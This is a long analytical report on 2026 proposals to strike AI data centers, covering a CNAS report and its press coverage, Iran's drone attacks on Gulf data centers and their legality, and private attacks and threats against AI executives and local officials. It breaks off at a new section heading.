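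Stokes's doubts about AGI also weaken the case for a strike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials see a 50 percent chance that China is close to AGI, a 50 percent chance that AGI would bring China lasting dominance, and a 60 percent chance that bombing would prevent it. A strike would then lower the chance of Chinese dominance by 15 percentage points. If the officials think a general war would be twice as bad as Chinese dominance, they should strike only if the added risk of war is below 7.5 percent. Officials who felt certain on the first two points would accept a risk of up to 30 percent. A planner who took the whole report seriously would therefore be much more cautious than one who read only the pages about bombing.

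One of the passages Wilkins quoted may not be about the United States in particular. In it, Stokes wrote that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leading state's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack. Wilkins took the laggard to be the United States, but in two of the report's phases one country is ahead, and either could be behind. The Post cited an Epoch AI estimate that American models were several months ahead of Chinese ones. If being behind is a reason to sabotage the leader, China had that reason in 2026, and the targets would have been American data centers. An American official who helped make such attacks respectable would weaken a norm that protected the United States more than China.

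The idea is also a poor basis for deterrence, because China would gain little by holding back. Yudkowsky's ban would have applied to everyone, including American companies, and Hendrycks and his coauthors imagined that each power would restrain the other. But here the United States, whose official policy is to win the race, would be threatening to bomb China if it got close to AGI first. China would have to accept American dominance to avoid being attacked. Chinese leaders who believed the threat would have good reason to hide or disperse their work rather than stop it.

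### From an online event to the headlines

At an online event on Thursday, September 3, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify taking extreme measures. Stokes added that thinking through the particulars would help policymakers work backward from the technology, as an earlier generation had learned about nuclear weapons and then worked "from the science to the policy implications". The comparison was about how officials should educate themselves and did not liken an attack on a data center to the use of a nuclear weapon.

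The South China Morning Post covered the report and the event together, under the headline "US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first". The headline is defensible, since Stokes had urged exactly that, but it left out the condition that China be close to AGI and the risk of war, both of which the story included. Headlines reach more people than the stories below them. The blogger ludditus, in *Quick Luddite Notes*, copied the headline and part of the text under the remark "Look who wants to start another war!"

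Wilkins's article appeared the next afternoon. Its headline had Stokes saying it was "time to consider" strikes, which made a contingency plan sound like advice to act immediately. Its opening joked about a "brilliant idea" to bomb the competition "to smithereens". The article also called Stokes a national security advisor. According to the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Jacob Stokes Bio* (2024), Stokes had worked on then Vice President Joe Biden's national security staff, as senior advisor to the vice president's national security advisor. Stokes was a former White House official, as the Post had written, but a more junior one than the title "national security advisor" would suggest to American readers.

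A less obvious error in the article may have changed the meaning more. Wilkins quoted Stokes's written sentence about crossing a major threshold, then wrote that Stokes "continues" with the remark about thinking through the particulars of "that". According to the Post, Stokes made the remark aloud at the event, about the intelligence that agencies would need. Placed after the written sentence, the remark seems to come from the report and to recommend thinking through the particulars of bombing.

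The article's quotations from the report are probably real, although one reader could not find them there and decided that they were fake. The complaint is understandable, because CNAS's web page for the report carries only the summary and introduction, where the words "bombing" and "espionage" do not appear. But the Post, Wilkins and Developpez.com each attributed different passages on force to the written report, and those passages are consistent with each other. The reader was right that the report is about much more than a contest between two countries, and that anyone who knew it only from the press would get the wrong idea of it.

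Wilkins also linked Stokes to Yudkowsky, who in 2023 had proposed destroying a rogue data center. The Post had not mentioned this proposal. The comparison was Wilkins's own, so it is not evidence that Stokes got the idea from the Time essay. Yudkowsky wanted nobody to build superhuman AI, while Stokes was worried about China building AGI before the United States did. The idea of a military attack was familiar at Stokes's think tank. In December 2025, CNAS (2025) republished a commentary from The Dispatch, a political magazine, that described military preemption and a crash program to build AGI as the two extremes of the AGI debate. The commentary advised starting from humility because nobody knew whether AGI was possible.

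By September 11, the headlines no longer mentioned the condition. Collins (2026), in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, written for the technology site TechRadar, phrased the proposal as a command and attributed it to Stokes. The same day, WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), a German article whose title means "crazy proposal", said that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centers. An AI-written entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), attributed the proposal to the whole think tank and said it had been "widely criticized as reckless", although the Post had quoted only one critic. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, warns that the database's entries do not represent its views.

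These changes matter because hardly anyone who reacts to a report like this has read it. Stokes made a conditional recommendation with a serious warning, but many people saw it presented as a call for war. Yudkowsky had the same experience, and others who publish on this subject probably will too. The distortion can both weaken and strengthen the norm against attack. It made the idea of attacking look more popular in Washington than it was, but it also made the idea look mad, and the more extreme headlines were mostly meant to ridicule it.

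### Critics in Washington and Shanghai

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, warned in the Post that strikes on Chinese data centers would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers. Hartung said it would be the height of recklessness to attack them because of how they "might or might not be used in the future". This is the usual objection to preventive war, and Stokes had already conceded part of it by calling strikes the option most likely to lead to war. But Stokes was asking for an exercise in which officials would rehearse the decision, and someone who thinks an attack would be a mistake could still support that. The better argument against the exercise is that China might find out about it and assume the worst, since Beijing would have no way of knowing whether the players had decided to bomb.

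Guancha, a nationalist news site based in Shanghai, used Hartung's phrase in the headline of *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), which means roughly "'Utterly reckless': US think tank actually proposes attacking Chinese data centers". The article was online by 7:41 a.m. on September 4 in Shanghai, still the evening of the event in Washington. It appeared about eighteen hours before Wilkins's article, so it was responding to the Post. Within two hours, China.com reposted the text on its military channel as *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), changing "attack" in the headline to "military strike".

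Guancha followed the Post fairly closely but made it more pointed. It put the Post reporter's phrase "extreme measures" in quotation marks and wrote that Stokes had even threatened preventive strikes. It also applied the nuclear comparison to the strikes themselves. Guancha itself argued that Stokes had turned a technology that does not yet exist into a reason to attack civilian infrastructure, and that this pushed a technological competition to the edge of a hot war. It acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a decision by the American government, but wrote that openly discussing strikes on Chinese data centers was enough to poison the atmosphere.

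That charge is about the effect of the writing, whether or not anyone acts on it, and it has some merit. Chinese officials preparing for talks about AI read the news, and the more suspicious among them can quote an American proposal to rehearse an attack. But Guancha and China.com spread the same discussion to an audience that would probably never have seen a CNAS report. McKeown argued, in the case of torture, that a public fight over a norm weakens it even when its defenders win. That argument would apply to the Chinese articles as well as to Stokes's. A more hopeful view is that the Chinese articles defended the norm. Guancha wrote that competition in technology is no reason to declare war, and accused some American politicians and think-tank figures of violating the basic norms of international relations by threatening strikes and espionage.

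A day later, Kankan News, part of a state-owned media group in Shanghai, interviewed Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. In Kankan News's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), Peng said Americans were starting to treat AGI as a weapon, to be contained and prevented like nuclear arms. Peng thought this was a mistake because AGI, unlike a nuclear bomb, would be the foundation of almost every future technology. Nobody calls the internet a weapon, Peng said. Peng took the talk of strikes as a sign that the United States was growing impatient in its competition with China.

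Peng was responding to a somewhat altered version of Stokes's argument. Kankan News had moved the nuclear comparison to the Cold War and placed it directly after the words "preventive strike", so it sounded like a proposal to treat China's data centers as the superpowers had treated each other's missiles. Peng's point still applies to anyone who would bomb a data center to prevent AGI. It may not reassure a rival, though, because a technology that underlies everything also underlies weapons. It does show how serious the consequences of a strike would be. Bombing the foundation of a country's economy would be more like bombing its power grid than a missile factory, and the country would probably respond accordingly.

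The same reasoning counts against MAIM, which took its name and much of its logic from nuclear strategy. MAIM depends on rulers fearing a moment when one country wins for good, and someone who thinks of AGI as another internet has little reason to expect one. Peng's remarks match the impression of two Americans, Hendrycks and Mazarr, that China showed little sign of thinking in MAIM's terms.

Neither Guancha nor Kankan News quoted a Chinese official on the report. Guancha's editorial repeated familiar government language that China has always wanted AI to serve people, with military uses under human control. Because Chinese media work under censorship, the articles suggest that the authorities did not mind readers being angry about the proposal. They don't show how the government would respond to a strike, and they don't commit it to anything. A foreign ministry statement that data centers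 are off limits to attack would have done much more to support a norm against such attacks, because other governments could have held China to it.

### Talks, plans and buildings

Stokes published the report after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In its introduction to the report, CNAS takes this as a sign that the prospects for AI diplomacy had improved. When the Post's story appeared, the two leaders were due to discuss AI governance in Washington later in September. Stokes said at the online event that the best outcome would be for both sides to find the talks constructive, and did not expect a breakthrough.

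Stokes saw no contradiction between talking to China and preparing to stop it. The report argues that policymakers will have to live with both rivalry and some coordination rather than choose one. The United States and the Soviet Union did much the same when they negotiated limits on missiles that each kept aimed at the other. The AI channel could also make the military option less dangerous. American officials could use it to ask about a Chinese project before drawing conclusions from satellite pictures, and each side could say privately what would alarm it. But the missile talks dealt with weapons that both governments already understood and could count. Data centers are mostly civilian, and if American officials asked detailed questions about one while the Pentagon was rehearsing how to bomb it, they would get very guarded answers.

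American and Israeli forces had already bombed at least two data centers in Tehran in March 2026, nearly six months before Stokes's report, after Iran hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf (Moffet and Travers 2026, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*). Those strikes took place during a war with a country that has no nuclear weapons, and they were not meant to prevent AGI. A strike on China could come in peacetime, and China has nuclear weapons. It has long pledged never to use them first, so in theory it should answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons, but few American planners would want to risk a war on the strength of that pledge.

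The September coverage reported no decision by either government to change its policy, where it builds data centers or how it defends them. Few changes would have been visible so soon, since a large data center takes a year or more to build and officials could hold the exercise that Stokes recommended in secret. CNAS had been close to the Obama and Biden administrations, so its advice was less likely to influence the Trump administration.

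Changes on the Chinese side would be even harder to trace to the report. Since 2022 China has had a national plan to build data centers in its western provinces, where land and electricity are cheaper. A new site deep inland could therefore look like a precaution against American bombers even if it was built there only for cheaper power. Buried halls, air defenses around a commercial site or a sudden split of one campus into many would be better evidence of precautions against attack, because they are expensive and don't reduce electricity costs. The Modern War Institute article on data center warfare points out that most Chinese and American data centers lie inside their own countries' borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. It adds that planners will have to think about defending them if much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen giant sites, a conclusion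 Chinese planners could reach from the war in the Gulf alone.

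## Iran's 2026 attacks and threats against data centers

Iran's attacks on data centers in the Gulf had nothing to do with AGI. The United States and Israel struck Iran's armed forces and senior leaders on February 28, 2026, and Iran responded with hundreds of drones and missiles against neighboring states. On March 1, its drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone soon landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. According to Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at that data center.

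### From the first strikes to the ceasefire

Cloud companies group their data centers into zones so that if one zone fails, the others can take over. Abuwasel (2026) points out in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* that Iran crippled two of Amazon's three zones in the Emirates at once, and that this backup is much less useful when most of the zones fail together. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off their power, and the water used to put out the fires caused more damage. People in the Emirates could not use some banking and food-delivery apps. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, lists the taxi and delivery service Careem and two payment companies among the businesses that lost service.

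On April 30, Amazon said it would need several more months to restore its services. In a notice quoted by Tom's Hardware, it warned that the Emirati sites could not reliably support customers' applications and urged customers to move elsewhere. Amazon also stopped billing in Bahrain and the UAE, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war*. A few drones can therefore put a commercial data center out of action for months, perhaps for as long as the six-month delay in Delaney's estimate of whether China could deter the United States. Delaney meant a delay to American AI as a whole, however, whereas these were cloud data centers whose customers Amazon could send to other countries.

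On March 5, American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran, one of which reportedly had links to the Revolutionary Guards, the branch of Iran's military that had claimed the Amazon strikes. About a week later, the Iranian news agency Tasnim named around 30 sites connected with Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies as "enemy technology infrastructure". At the end of March, the Guards threatened 18 American companies. TechSpot reported that the list included Boeing and Tesla, so the threats extended beyond cloud computing.

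What Iran hit after that is harder to establish, partly because Iran had reason to exaggerate its successes and the Gulf governments had reason to play them down. SMEX reports more damage to Amazon's sites in Bahrain in March and April. Bahrain's interior ministry acknowledged an attack on April 1 but did not name the company or the type of facility. When Iran said it had attacked an Oracle data center in Dubai, the emirate's media office called this "fake news". A day later, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*, the same office announced that debris from an interception had fallen on the front of Oracle's building.

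On April 3, the Guards threatened Stargate, OpenAI's AI campus then under construction in Abu Dhabi. Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari named the site in a video. DataCentreNews UK's *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* (2026) reports that Iran would act if the United States carried out its own threats against Iranian power plants. A ceasefire came within a week, and Iran apparently never attacked the campus.

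### Rezaei's threats

The ceasefire left most of the dispute unresolved. A further agreement in June broke down, and the United States kept up a naval blockade and occasionally struck Iranian targets. On October 12, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council and a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, gave an interview to the state broadcaster Press TV, which ran it under a headline saying that Iran would target American technology across the region, including data centers and AI sites, if attacked again (Press TV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026)). Later that month, Reuters reported that Iran had also drawn up plans to cut undersea internet cables in the Gulf and was promising "no more red lines" if the war resumed (carried by The Straits Times as *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026)).

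Rezaei, wearing his Guards uniform, went further in an interview that CNN published on November 30, threatening the AI data centers that American companies are building in the region. He said that "the heart of the US economy is now right under our feet" and predicted that attacking the data centers would start an economic crisis worse than the crash of 1929, which no American family's investments would escape (Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*). Some Americans who dislike data centers welcomed the threat, according to TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026).

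Stephen N R's Gulf News article *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* (2026) found the prediction unconvincing. Rezaei offered no evidence for it, the Gulf states can shoot down many drones and missiles, and the International Energy Agency expects about half of the world's data center market to be in the United States by 2030. Losing billions of dollars' worth of buildings is also very different from a long depression. But the threat could work even if the prediction is wrong. Technology companies have driven much of the American stock market's growth, and a much smaller fall than the one in 1929 might still make a president hesitate.

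### Deterrence with AI as the hostage

Yudkowsky and the MAIM paper proposed using force, or the threat of it, to stop dangerous AI projects, while Rezaei is threatening data centers to deter an attack on Iran. Under his stated condition, an American company could train a superintelligence in Abu Dhabi without giving Iran a reason to bomb it. AI matters to his threat because investors have put so much money into it, much as oil tankers matter when Iran threatens the Strait of Hormuz.

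The threat has some advantages over MAIM as deterrence. A major attack on Iran is easier to recognize than a recursion on a company's servers. The United States can comply by leaving Iran alone, without giving up any AI. Iran has also shown that it is willing to hit data centers, having done so once. But it is unclear how large an attack on Iran must be to trigger retaliation. American forces have continued what they call limited or defensive strikes, and Iran has not responded by destroying an AI campus. The companies and their Gulf hosts would also lose the most but do not decide whether the United States goes to war, so the threat has to work through their influence in Washington or through the stock market.

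Iran's threat, like Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), works only while data centers are vulnerable to attack. If Rezaei frightens American companies into building elsewhere, Iran will have fewer data centers to threaten.

Iran also had ordinary military reasons for the March strikes. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, lists several, including hurting America's Gulf allies, using up their scarce air-defense missiles and imposing economic costs on Iran's enemies. RUSI adds that hitting a data center can reveal which important services depend on it.

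There is no sign that Iranian officials drew on Western writing about striking AI projects. Neither the reasons Iran gave in March nor the published accounts of Rezaei's interviews mention Yudkowsky, MAIM, Stokes or the danger of AI escaping control. This is not conclusive, since officials seldom name what they have read, and Rezaei spoke a few weeks after Stokes's proposal made international news. But Iran had threatened American technology sites months earlier, and it could already see how much trouble the first strikes had caused.

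If any Western writing helped Iran choose its targets, it was more likely a warning than a call for strikes. Moffet and Travers note that on the eve of the war, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warned that the Gulf's heavy investment in computing had created a vulnerability. An enemy could have read the warning as advice on what to hit, but Iran is just as likely to have identified the vulnerability on its own.

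### What armies may attack

The UN Charter governs whether Iran could use force against the Emirates and Bahrain. The law of armed conflict separately governs how states fight once a war has begun, and it binds the aggressor and the victim equally. Its basic rule is that armies may attack military objectives but not civilian objects. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the 1977 treaty that contains this definition, but the same rules bind them as customary law.

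Whether a data center is a lawful target depends on what the building does now and what its users intend it to do later. A site that stores military intelligence or runs software for choosing targets would easily pass both tests. Just Security contrasts it with a site that holds only the personnel files of government park rangers. Amazon's contract to provide cloud computing to the Pentagon does not make every Amazon building a target, because the particular building has to serve the military. An army also may not attack a data center merely because someone once used it to train a model that soldiers now run elsewhere.

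These rules would also apply to the strikes that Yudkowsky and others proposed, since bombing another state's territory would normally start an armed conflict if there was not one already. A data center does not become a military objective just because it endangers humanity. The attacker would have to show that the model was helping, or was meant to help, the other side's armed forces. The American or Chinese government could probably make that case against the other's leading laboratories, because both militaries want the best AI. The case would be much harder to make against a private company training a dangerous model for civilian customers.

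An attacker must determine a building's use before striking it, and the prevailing view is that it must treat the building as civilian if in doubt. Iranian state television said that the Guards had struck the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in helping the enemy. Taken literally, this would mean that Iran attacked the sites to find out whether attacking them was lawful. According to Just Security, it is more likely that Iran suspected military use without being sure. In that case, the legal question is how much doubt it had.

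There is no public evidence that any armed force was using Amazon's Gulf sites. American rules generally require government data to stay on American soil or on military bases unless an official approves an exception. But armies want the computers that run their AI to be close to the fighting, because speed matters in battle. If American forces did use the Amazon sites, they probably did so to run AI rather than store secrets, according to Just Security.

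Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a data center that is a military objective is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as disabling particular servers by cyberattack where that would be enough. Both rules are hard to apply to a building that serves both a bank and an army, and governments disagree about how to apply them. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts damage to the civilian servers in such a building as collateral damage. The United States and Israel do not, because they consider the whole building a target, and this view gives Iran more legal freedom to bomb an American company's data center.

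On either view, harm outside the building counts if the attacker could foresee it and it leads to death, injury or physical damage. A hospital's loss of a critical service therefore weighs against the attack, but customers being unable to open a banking app does not, unless the failure leads to something like severe hunger. If an army keeps copies of its data elsewhere, destroying one copy gains the attacker little, so less civilian harm would make the attack excessive.

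Rezaei's November threat is even harder to defend than the March strikes. A data center under construction does not yet help any army, and he promised a market crash, which is not a military advantage. Iran could argue that American forces plan to use these sites once they open, but Rezaei did not make that argument in the published accounts of the interview.

### How others judged the strikes

The legal scholars who examined the March strikes agreed on most of the law but differed on how much they could conclude from limited facts. Just Security concluded that the attacks were unlawful if the data centers had no military use, and that even if they had one, too little was known to judge whether the attacks were proportionate. Moffet and Travers of Queen's University Belfast called the strikes likely war crimes because nothing indicated that the sites served a military purpose. That is a strong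 conclusion to draw from public information, since armies hide their use of data centers, but Iran was responsible for knowing whether the sites had a military use, and it published no proof that they did. Moffet and Travers lacked the information to judge the American and Israeli bombing in Tehran, but warned that it too risked being indiscriminate.

Others blamed the way armies and companies now share computers. SMEX argued that data centers should not be lawful targets, and wanted governments and operators to keep military and civilian work separate to prevent them from becoming so. Scholars interviewed by The Intercept (2026) thought an army's use of the cloud could make the cloud a target, much like a weapons factory. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) put much of the blame on Washington for making investment in the Gulf a test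 of loyalty and then giving the data centers military uses. This may be a fair criticism of the policy, but it does not show that the military used the buildings Iran hit.

The governments involved did little to claim special protection for data centers. Officials in Dubai and Bahrain said as little as they could. The United States and Israel also bombed data centers within days, which made it harder for them to object to such attacks. On March 2 the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had complained about "stupid rules of engagement". Moffet and Travers feared that such talk would weaken what protection data centers have.

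Leeds Beckett University (2026) discussed whether investors can claim compensation for such attacks under the 2,660 investment agreements now in force. Many of these agreements oblige the host country to take reasonable care to protect foreign property, so an American company might bring a claim against the Emirates, even though the Emirates was itself a victim of the attack. Hickey, Glick and colleagues (2026), lawyers who advise companies, warned in *In the Line of Fire* that national security exceptions could defeat such claims. They suggested publicizing a site's civilian nature and the harm an attack would do, since an attacker is legally required to consider that harm. They also recommended separating military from civilian work, but admitted that many companies cannot yet do so.

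### Protecting the sites

*Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that data center operators prepare for hackers and natural disasters but not for military attack. The United Arab Emirates began preparing air defenses around Stargate, OpenAI's data center there, according to Ynetnews' *Iran targets OpenAI's $30B UAE data center, threatens 'total destruction' in warning*. Missile batteries assigned to data centers are unavailable to protect airports or desalination plants.

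The main alternative is to spread the buildings out. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommended this on March 9, along with treating data centers as critical infrastructure and planning for more than cyberattacks. The Emirates took the same approach in September when it decided to break up its planned campus.

The effect on investment was mixed. Pure DC, a British operator, paused all its investments in the region after one of its Emirati facilities was damaged. In May, *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argued that Iran had tried to make investors hesitate and had failed. Later changes to the Abu Dhabi campus suggest that Soliman was right that Iran had not deterred investment, but that Iran did change what the money would be spent on. Insurance may add to costs, because property policies commonly exclude war damage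 and owners have to buy separate cover. Stephen N R expected that disruption to the Gulf's AI projects could push up premiums.

In Washington, the strikes led to more advice than policy. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* stressed modern armies' dependence on commercial technology companies and called for a policy of deterring attacks on data. In an opinion article reported by Fortune (2026), retired Air Force general David Deptula called data "a strategic asset." But in June, American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) found that no federal agency was responsible for leading the national response to an attack on data centers.

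In a June analysis for the Modern War Institute, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College called data centers "key terrain", the military term for ground that gives a marked advantage to whoever holds it. They wanted commanders to plan how to defend data centers as well as how to use them. They gave Taiwan as an example. Most scenarios for a Chinese invasion focus on the major ports or the area around Taipei in the north, but Taiwan is building AI data centers in the south, and China might want to capture those intact. Vogt and Kollars based their analysis on Iran's attacks and the growing size of AI campuses, and did not mention superintelligence or any of the earlier proposals to strike data centers.

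### Whether the attacks did more than the essays

The attacks have had much more visible effects than the essays. Within months, the war had led to retaliation in kind, published target lists, a threat from Iran's top security official, air defense preparations and a redesigned campus. Nothing comparable followed from Yudkowsky's essay or the MAIM paper. UNIDIR, the Modern War Institute and the lawyers who advise technology companies all started from the March strikes when they wrote about the danger to data centers.

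It is less clear that the attacks weakened a norm. Data centers were protected like any other civilian object, but no special rule covered them. By claiming in March that the sites supported enemy forces, Iran implicitly accepted that it needed a military reason to strike them. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, this was a dispute about how a norm applies, which can strengthen the norm if others insist on a proper answer. Scholars insisted on one, but governments mostly did not. Rezaei's threats are more worrying because they treat economic damage as a sufficient reason to attack. If Iran carried them out and other states did not object, the protection of civilian property would weaken in a way that the March strikes alone did not cause.

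The war also did little to settle whether a state may attack a data center in peacetime to stop a dangerous AI, especially if the data center belongs to a nuclear power. The attacks probably made such a strike easier to imagine, and an official proposing one can now cite real attacks on data centers instead of an essay.

States could still agree on a rule protecting data centers. UNIDIR suggests discussing the protection of infrastructure that serves both civilians and armies in a new United Nations forum on digital security. Since 2015, UN groups have produced voluntary norms against cyber operations that damage critical infrastructure, but these do not cover drone strikes. A broader rule would need the support of Iran, Israel and the United States, all of which bombed data centers in the first week of March.

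## Private calls to destroy data centers

Yudkowsky, MIRI, Hendrycks and Stokes all wrote about what governments should do. But a reader can accept a writer's view that the danger is real and that force is a fitting response, yet ignore the condition that only a state should use it. In 2026 people in North America attacked or threatened AI executives, AI offices and local officials who had backed data centers. If proposals for state force had inspired these people, they would probably have targeted large data centers, given extinction or a rival's superintelligence as their reason, and cited the writers who proposed strikes. One suspect did write about extinction, but the targets in that case were a house and an office. There is no known case of anyone attacking a data center to prevent extinction.

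### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and started a small fire at the gate. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was injured. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors, with a list of names and supposed addresses and an appeal for others to join him. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that the document also discussed "our impending extinction". These are allegations, and he is presumed innocent.

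This case has a thin but documented link to writers who want data centers struck. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Substack account in Moreno-Gama's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty backed by force. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*, Moreno-Gama called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" on a chat server linked to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt frontier AI. The name comes from the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

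So he probably knew the argument about extinction well. But the passages that prosecutors quoted in their announcement do not mention Yudkowsky, a treaty or airstrikes, and his idea of violence may have come from elsewhere. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, says that months earlier he had suggested "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of shooting the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. The attack on Altman resembles the murder of an executive much more than it resembles an air force bombing a data center. The man's parents said that he had recently had a mental health crisis, according to *How a fiery attack on Sam Altman's home unfolded*. Predictions of extinction may well have motivated him, but there is no sign that he got the idea of attacking from proposals for state force.

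An earlier scare came from inside the protest movement. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Sam Kirchner was threatening to "murder people" at the company's San Francisco offices. Kirchner had cofounded Stop AI, which holds illegal but nonviolent protests at AI companies. He had allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). He then disappeared and was still missing in April, but no attack followed.

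Barr (2026) reported in *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* that gunfire struck Altman's home days after the firebombing. The motive for the shooting remains unclear.

### Data centers as a local grievance

Most of the other incidents grew out of disputes over particular data centers or the resources they consume. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilor, who was at home with his eight-year-old son. The attacker left a note that read "No data centers", according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*. Gibson had backed a data center in his district the week before. Police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident" but gave no suspect or motive, The Spokesman-Review reported. The note suggests local opposition and contains nothing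 about extinction.

The treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned in May, citing death threats over a data center under construction there. A city in Kansas received so many threats that it stopped taking in-person comments at meetings, according to Gizchina's *Rising Tensions* (2026). In June, the FBI disrupted a plot to kill senior officials at a White House event. The plotters' many grievances included data centers' water use. In July, activists from the Dutch branch of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, threw balloons filled with chemicals at a Microsoft data center. They complained about electricity use and the power of the very rich.

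In November, an Arizona grand jury indicted a 23-year-old man over a June explosion and fire at an electrical substation in Mesa, according to *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation* (Corrado, 2026). *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation* (Rossmann, 2026) notes that the substation powers a nearby data center, but it is not clear that the data center was the target.

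On the night of September 15, about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at the Montreal offices of Mila, an AI research institute. One slogan was "burn the data centers". Police arrested a 25-year-old woman nearby and later released her without conditions, according to *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (The Canadian Press, 2026). *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that vandals also hit another AI company's building nearby, and connects the damage to anxiety about an AI doomsday. The slogan alone does not support that reading, and Mila is an odd target for someone who fears AI doom and knows the field, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could cause human extinction.

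The reports on these local cases do not link any attacker to Yudkowsky, MAIM or Stokes. They also do not cite job losses or the war with Iran as a motive, though one might have expected both to anger people.

The Soufan Center, a nonprofit that studies political violence, found a similar mix of complaints in posts about data centers that it collected for a year, mainly from X and Reddit. In its report *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), the main complaints are about electricity and water. Hundreds of posts and comments, a small fraction of the total, contained threatening language, and most direct threats of violence were against infrastructure. The center searched for talk of data centers rather than AI in general, so it probably missed much of the discussion of extinction.

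The most serious attacks, however, were on homes. If online threats are mostly against buildings but attackers mostly go after people, the posts don't reliably show who is in danger. One explanation, which experts call a "substitution effect" according to Gizchina, is that executives and companies have tightened security, so angry people turn to local officials, who have no guards and whose addresses are public. An April study by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point also found grievances shifting from executives to local officials, the Miami Herald reports.

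### Jokes about Iran, and votes

When Rezaei threatened American data centers in the Gulf in November, many Americans on social media asked Iran to hit the ones near them instead. Some posted addresses, and others posted a map of every data center in the country. *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026) quotes one person who joked that Iran was "casually threatening to save humanity".

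These replies are weak evidence that Americans would accept an attack. TechSpot judged that most of them were jokes, and Rezaei had threatened only sites in the Middle East, so people could invite a strike on their own neighborhood without putting themselves at risk. People who reply to a celebrity news site's post on X are not a representative sample of the public, and the funniest replies spread furthest. Some replies may not have come from Americans, since covert Chinese campaigns have tried to turn Americans against data centers. The jokes may also depend on the norm against violence more than they weaken it, because they work only if everyone knows that people aren't supposed to want a foreign power to bomb their neighborhood. The addresses are more worrying, because a stranger could use one even if the person who posted it was joking.

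Votes and polls are much better evidence of what people want. In the November midterm elections, voters backed 40 of 41 local ballot measures on restricting data centers, according to Landymore. Campaigners tend to put such measures on the ballot where they expect to win, so the result exaggerates nationwide opposition, but polls also show strong opposition. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans oppose the construction of AI data centers in their area, and in another poll 57 percent thought AI was bad for society.

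None of these figures measures approval of violence. Seven in ten American adults is more than 150 million people, and only a handful of people have attacked anyone or anything over data centers. Just Security notes that most Americans reject political violence, though they worry that it is getting worse. Opponents of data centers also have less reason to turn to violence than most angry people, because lawful methods are working. More than 500 local governments have restricted data centers, and New York has imposed a statewide moratorium on the largest. People who fear extinction can't count these restrictions as victories, because they believe a superintelligence built in another state or country would still kill them.

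### The case against private violence

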